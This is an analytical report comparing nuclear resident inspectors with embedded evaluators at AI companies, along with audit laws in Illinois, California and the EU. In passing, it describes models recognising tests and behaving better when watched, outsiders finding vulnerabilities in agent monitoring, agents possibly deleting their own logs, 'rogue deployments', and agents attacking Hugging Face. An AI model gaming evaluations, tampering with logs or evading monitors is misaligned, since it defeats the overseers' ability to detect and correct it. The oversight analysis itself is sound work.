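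Independence and support are harder to measure. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, an advocacy group then campaigning against the NRC, cites a 1993 Inspector General's report in which NRC inspectors said they had been "dissuaded from finding violations". That is a more direct form of the pressure Beim described among bank examiners. *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that only about half the residents in a later Inspector General's survey felt adequately supported. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported a case about inconsistent guidance on residents' tours of duty and objectivity, so the agency was still having trouble with its rotation rule nearly 50 years after the programme began.

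Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel over several years while resident inspectors were on site. Workers found it in 2002.

### Random selection and surprise

The best evidence that inspections can reduce harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Workplaces often improve after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, and random selection keeps that improvement from being mistaken for an effect of inspection.

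Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than those not inspected. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that inspected much more dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that injury rates there were two to four times the national average. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9% reduction. Since the two studies found similar effects for different regulators, it is fairly safe to conclude that these inspections reduce injuries.

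Neither study shows that surprise makes inspections more effective. American safety inspectors generally may not warn employers in advance, so the studies compared unannounced inspections with no inspection at all. Announced inspections might have prevented as many injuries, because a guard rail repaired the day before an inspection still protects workers afterward.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise directly by randomly assigning 23 public hospitals in Denmark to announced or unannounced accreditation visits, in which surveyors checked 113 indicators of good practice. They expected the unannounced visits to find more failures, but the failure rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at the hospitals that had no warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many accreditation standards concern policies and routines that a hospital can't create or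 hide in a few weeks. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so the ones with the most to hide may have stayed out.

Surprise seems to matter more when a company can change its behaviour for a day. Under American air-quality rules, some monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days they were off. The gap averaged under 2% but was larger in areas close to breaking the limit. KPMG behaved similarly when it used stolen inspection lists to improve its audit files.

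People may also behave better when they know inspectors are in the building. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that patients admitted to American hospitals during unannounced accreditation visits were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the weeks before and after (7.03% versus 7.21%). This is only a correlation, but the hospitals did not choose the dates of the visits. If the improvement ends when the inspectors leave, a permanent inspector might prolong it, or the effect might fade as staff get used to the inspector.

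Random selection also has a drawback, since it ignores what inspectors already know. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the number of inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that visits to plants the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits, because its staff had a good idea which plants were the worst. An auditor at an AI company could therefore spend most of her time on the systems she suspects and the rest on randomly chosen ones, to learn whether her suspicions are accurate.

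### Why the results may not extend to disasters

These studies measure things that happen often, such as injuries, routine violations and daily pollution. Suppose the 409 inspected workplaces and their 409 controls each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and inspection halved that risk. Over four years, the researchers would expect about 1.6 disasters among the controls and 0.8 among the inspected workplaces. They could not tell this difference from chance, even though inspection had halved the risk.

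Core damage at nuclear plants is also too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so the NRC tracks precursors, events in which a plant lost some of its protection against core damage.

Injuries and disasters also have different causes. At Texas City, for example, the injury rate improved before the explosion. Inspections could still help prevent rare disasters if they made managers more careful in general, but the California study can't show that. At an AI developer, frequent visits would probably reduce problems that resemble workplace violations, such as unread alarms and skipped reviews. There is much less reason to expect them to reveal a model that hides what it can do.

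### The parts of the resident model

The resident programme combines six functions, and a company or government could copy some of them without the others.

| Function | How the NRC provides it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | At least two residents per plant, including some nights and weekends | The outsider sees what the company has prepared for the visit |
| Unrestricted access | Entry equal to an employee's, with no warning to staff | The company decides which rooms, records and people she sees |
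| Authority | Plants must correct violations, and the NRC can issue fines and orders | Managers can thank her for a finding and carry on |
| Rotation | No more than seven years at one plant, and limits on social contact | She may come to share the staff's view of what is normal |
| Grading scale | Four colours, with a response attached to each | Every finding becomes a negotiation about how much it matters |
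| Specialist office | Regional engineers and risk analysts who hear from her every morning | She faces problems outside her expertise alone |

Presence and access are the easiest features to copy because a company can grant them by contract, though it can also withdraw them. Authority normally has to come from a law, but a company could bind itself to some extent, for example by giving an outsider the right to publish any finding or take it to the board. Rotation is difficult when few people have the skills, and it does little to keep evaluators independent if they plan to work for the company next.

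The specialist office is easy to overlook because it is not at the plant. The 2026 changes keep both residents at every plant but cut the regional teams' hours, and the commissioners have ordered training so that residents can take over some of the specialists' work. If the reviews planned for 2028 separate the residents' findings from the teams', they will provide better evidence of how much of the model's value depends on the specialist office.

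An AI company could not copy the NRC's grading scale, because the colours depend on a calculated chance of core damage and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe. A cruder scale could count the remaining barriers. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed would get the lowest severity grade, one that got out but was stopped within minutes by an alarm would get a middle grade, and one that outsiders noticed before the company did would get the highest. The company and the inspector would have to agree on the response to each grade before the first incident, while neither knows whose project the response will delay.

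## Embedded evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, which would give these evaluators the on-site presence and access that nuclear resident inspectors have. Most disputes since then have been about the other parts of an inspector's job, especially what evaluators may publish and whether employees can safely talk to them.

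### From a pledge to desks in the office

METR, the nonprofit that has had the deepest access to the companies, once wrote in an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. By spring 2026 its work was much closer to an audit. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

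On 12 September Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and offered embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

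Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

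On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it says it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it.

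NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system in which METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, where Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters. An independent opinion would be especially useful on this subject, but Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing one. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

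OpenAI has announced less about its terms. It said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should control their findings, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. In November it named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. METR and Redwood Research have also continued to work there. In October they published the results of a test in which one employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. These monitoring tests resemble the live tests of offshore barriers and are the best evidence so far that outsiders with inside access find weaknesses the company had missed.

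### Who controls the report

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In October, a Reuters story in The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

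Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

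The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the secret facts are often the ones that determine the risk. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model is valuable to a rival, and it also helps an evaluator judge what the model might be able to do.

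METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic's approval right over new firms is harder to defend, because an evaluator on probation has the strongest reason to please the company.

Redaction is only one source of pressure on evaluators. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but it took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. In response to OpenAI's comments, they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but stood by their findings. They praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers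 from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. A better redaction clause would not have removed this pressure, because OpenAI could still decline to invite them next time.

### Observers, rivals and other business

Reuters also reported two proposals to prevent leaks. Under one, company employees would watch embedded teams as they worked. Under the other, evaluators embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

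A company observer might catch an evaluator copying files she had no reason to read, but would also learn which employees spoke frankly, and employees who expect that will say less. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would not be private with an observer in the room. A company could instead log what evaluators open on its systems without monitoring their conversations.

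The ban on working for two labs is sensible for an individual but harmful if it covers a whole organisation, since few organisations can do this work and comparisons between companies are valuable. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better because it restricts the team rather than the whole organisation. The six team members work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

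Accenture's other business with Anthropic also raises concern about a conflict of interest. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reports that the two companies formed an alliance in December 2025 and set up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group. They also developed a joint product to help companies put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of their software development. If Faculty published a damning report on Claude, Accenture, its parent company, might lose sales. Anthropic defends the choice by arguing that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge is a real qualification, but it comes from the commercial work that creates the conflict.

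In financial auditing, consulting fees did not clearly make auditors more lenient, which is a reason not to overstate this concern. But Enron shows how bad the exceptions can be, and an evaluator's first contract with a new industry is a poor time to find out whether that contract is one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money should make it easier for METR to walk away from a company that imposes bad terms, but METR still depends on AI companies to grant it access.

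### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual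 property. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups, but did not describe a specific contact with evaluators.

OpenAI disputes this. It said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary that largely sides with the researchers, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

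The public facts don't show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that privacy or employment law keeps it from publishing, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring came out two weeks after their letter, though it may have been done before the dismissals.

Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to volunteer less to evaluators, who learn much of what they know this way. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, and by letting an evaluator or a board committee read the dismissal file. If the file shows a serious leak unrelated to safety work, OpenAI would benefit from having someone independent confirm it.

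### The evaluators' minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) as an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture contract. It had more than 100 signatories that day, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200. The table compares the letter's five conditions with what Anthropic, the company with the most detailed public terms, had done by November.

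| Condition | What the signatories want | Anthropic's arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; disclosed and reduced conflicts; no ownership or control by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | METR takes no payment; Accenture sells products with Anthropic |
| Different viewpoints | Several expert organisations across the main risks, free to publish disagreements with one another and with staff | METR, SecureBio and Faculty, with more in discussion |
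| Transparency | Openness about methods, findings, access and terms; direct contact with the board; time-limited redactions for a few purposes | METR publishes without a veto; SecureBio needs approval |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR has its own donors; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff who assess risk, and candid one-to-one talks; customer data may be excluded | Close to this for METR, except for model architecture and legally privileged material |

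Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain from these conditions, or work for METR or SecureBio. Their interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most of the conditions match what resident inspectors already have. The signatories also wrote that embedding should complement wider public transparency rather than replace it.

The conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them, a problem that the OpenAI dismissals raised three weeks later. They also allow redactions that protect critical intellectual property, so a company could meet the transparency condition and still remove most of the evidence behind a finding, as Anthropic did in November.

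### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first substantial test of what an outsider with deep access can learn and publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the work began well before the embedding pledge and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. The redaction right it announced for the embedded team is narrower, so later reports may include more.

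METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were speeding up the development of their successors. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. The staff reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, including results for unreleased models.

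The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval reflects uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (barely any acceleration) to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model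 made them around 12 times as productive.

METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing a secret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also said it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this forecast.

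Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give rivals "a roadmap", making the risks worse. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

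This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to other outsiders. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. A second evaluator, perhaps from a government institute, could read the unredacted version and say whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would repeat the check that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, without revealing anything to competitors.

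METR's access had already proved useful in a companion paper, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the two papers, compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

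A board member or regulator who read only the public version would have been more reassured than Anthropic's own analysts were, though nothing in it was plainly false. METR could see the difference because it had both versions. In May it had also criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration. Detection and reporting have therefore worked fairly well here, within the limits of the redactions. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of where it stands against its safety framework, which will be the first evidence of whether problems get corrected.

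### Four companies in one report

METR used a different procedure for its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which came out in May. It tested the companies' internal models, read the models' written reasoning, reviewed non-public information about how the companies used them, and surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI tools. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts.

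METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The conclusion was about the industry and singled out no company, which may be why four competitors agreed to take part. But readers can't tell which company has the weakest controls, so that company feels little pressure to improve. Participation was also voluntary. A company that disliked its private report could stay out of the next assessment, and the first to leave would probably be one with something to hide.

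A pooled report allows comparisons between companies, and a resident team can follow one company's weakness until someone fixes it, so the two complement each other.

### How far this resembles a resident inspector

| Function | Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | At least two at each plant all year | Six people with office space |
| Access | Immediate entry equal to a regular employee's | Close to that of internal risk assessors, with three exclusions |
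| Authority to stop work | The regulator can issue orders | None in law; the team can publish and persuade |
| Publication | The regulator publishes assessments every quarter | METR decides, subject to redactions in set categories |
| Rotation | No more than seven years at one plant | No limit announced |
| Legal footing | Federal law | An agreement between METR and Anthropic |

Anthropic itself compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner answers to a supervisor who can order the bank to hold more capital, whereas METR's strongest sanction is a critical report.

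Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, disputes the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But six full-time evaluators would put in around 10,000 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 hours of routine inspection at a typical nuclear site before the 2026 cuts. The nuclear inspectors achieve more per hour because they have a list of what to inspect, a scale for grading what they find and specialists to call. METR has to invent much of this while the models change. For that reason, Krell's advice to treat the arrangement as a pilot is sound, but adding evaluators without a method would help less than he suggests.

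### Surprise, when the thing inspected can notice

An evaluator with a desk at the company can ask for last Sunday's alarms, or choose at random which employee to interview, without announcing a visit. Staff may behave better for a while when they know she is there, but they can't easily rewrite a year of records.

Models pose a new problem because they sometimes notice that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising an artificial situation in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε*. A model that suspects it is being tested tends to follow its rules more strictly. METR also found that GPT-5 was somewhat aware of being evaluated (Lightnews 2025, a copy of METR's posts), which it learned only because OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning.

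Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 13% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 1.7%, which is close enough. If it recognises 90%, she will measure 0.2%, and more than half of all 300-test runs will show no misbehaviour. The 13% figure also counts only the tests that the model showed it recognised, so it misses any that the model recognised without giving a sign.

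A model may behave better when it recognises a test. A bad result is therefore still strong evidence, but a good one is weaker evidence than it would be for a fire damper, which works no better when an inspector is watching. Evaluators can partly compensate by examining what models did in ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise. This requires internal logs, which is perhaps the best technical argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

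The logs have to be trustworthy too. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. An embedded evaluator should therefore test for herself, early on, whether the agents she is checking can alter or delete their own logs.

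## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI systems but does not yet require any company to be audited. The European Union can examine models itself. Six companies have made a voluntary promise at the White House.

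### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, over $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the one Anthropic proposed for its aviation-style federal law.

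Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, protection against theft, and risks from models that it uses only internally. Once a year it must hire a third party to audit whether it has done both, so the auditor checks the company mostly against rules that the company wrote. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material departures, and recommend improvements.

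The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given those staff real power. This goes further than Anthropic's current yearly review, which covers only procedure. A good auditor could use this requirement to find out whether the responsible executive has ever delayed a release, though a poor one could probably satisfy it by checking only an organisation chart and a job description.

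The auditor may see all materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or keep copies. That would make it hard for another auditor to check her work later by reading her file, as accounting inspectors do. The Act has no provisions on private interviews, live tests or unannounced visits.

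Under the Act, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules would stop the crudest abuses, but a company could still replace a strict auditor, the problem the experiment in Gujarat addressed. The Act also doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

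Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. The state receives the same redacted copy. If a developer removed most of the evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's October assessment, Illinois officials would know little more than the public. The Act exempts any unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to receive some, but no provision entitles officials to one.

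A bad finding has limited consequences. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include skipping the audit and breaking the developer's own framework. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, $3 million is about 79 minutes of revenue. The law sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor found and doesn't require the next auditor to check whether it was fixed. Because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, they also have a reason to keep them vague. A developer can loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

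The incident-reporting rules are faster than the audit but narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deceiving the developer's monitoring counts if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore have gone unreported under this law, and also under Anthropic's proposal.

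New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois law as closely following New York's amended Act and California's SB 53, with a mandatory audit as the main addition. The New York and California laws require developers to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, but they do not require an outsider to confirm that the published account is true.

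### California: rules for auditors before a duty to hire one

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider each applicant's expertise and conflicts of interest, and to set out how it would suspend a designation. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but the law gives them a modest incentive to do so. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI, it can point to an audit, which the court must treat as relevant but not conclusive.

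The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. This is weaker than the system for accountants, in which inspectors choose which files to review without waiting for a complaint.

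AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit. Without that extension, an auditor can apply for a job at the company days after giving it a favourable report. Bak-Coleman criticised a similar gap in the evaluators' own standard.

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027. The order also asked for advice on whether developers should have to accept auditors stationed in their labs.

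### What California's experts recommended

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. State agencies wrote it with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. It recommends that the state set minimum standards for developers and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement. State standards would correct the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that companies write the standard themselves.

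California's proposal would also strengthen the auditors' position. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says licensed organisations would assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assignment has better experimental support than anything else in the report, but the legislature could still drop it because the recommendation is only to consider it.

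The experts also recommend a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing service. This could discourage longer and deeper audits, because companies that bought them would pay more into the fund. A flat charge on large developers would raise money without that effect.

The governor had asked about stationing auditors in the labs, but CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include it. Continuous assessment might still bring auditors into the labs in practice.

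The state could also order a company to shut down a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The company could ask a court to suspend the order, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and an investigation would follow each order. Developers would have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down. Nuclear regulators have similar authority. But this power depends on somebody noticing the danger, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The recommended 48-hour deadline for incident reports, down from 15 days, helps only after the company knows about the incident.

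None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Powers in Europe and promises in Washington

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough or to investigate a risk to the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the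 maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest single fine in Illinois.

These powers began to apply only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how readily the Commission will use them. Routine outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, which lets developers choose their own evaluators and skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The Commission therefore has strong powers to act on a suspicion, but it depends largely on the companies for the routine testing that might raise one.

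Outside auditors will probably start soonest under the White House Accord of September 2026, because its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to hire them by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The accord also sends the auditor's report and the internal team's report to the same board committee, which makes it harder for managers to soften bad news before it reaches the board. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can hire a lenient auditor or ignore a finding without breaking the law. Without detailed standards, auditors could also examine different things at each company, leaving the public unable to compare the results.

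The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote, so it had not yet passed committee. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require outside audits at least roughly equivalent to those Illinois requires. A federal law that required only testing would not qualify, although Congress could override state laws outright.

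### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest private proposal, in which auditors would examine the whole company. Because audits differ greatly in how much they can prove, the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At level 3 they would take even less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

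For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. A level 1 auditor might test the filters on the public product, find that they worked and learn nothing about contractors' chats. A level 2 auditor could ask for a list of every route people use to reach the model and check the filters on each, which would expose the gap if the list were complete. A level 4 auditor would not have to trust the list, perhaps because she could compare it with records that the company can't alter.

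Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's team at Anthropic probably already works at something like level 2 on the subjects it covers, though it could include little of what it saw in its public report. The level describes how much the auditor can know, even if redactions keep that information from the public.

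The proposal handles changes to models better than any of the laws. Auditors would specify the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as a particular model running with a particular filter, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. They would review things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor settings automatically in between. This resembles the way the nuclear regulator combines specialist teams with a daily presence.

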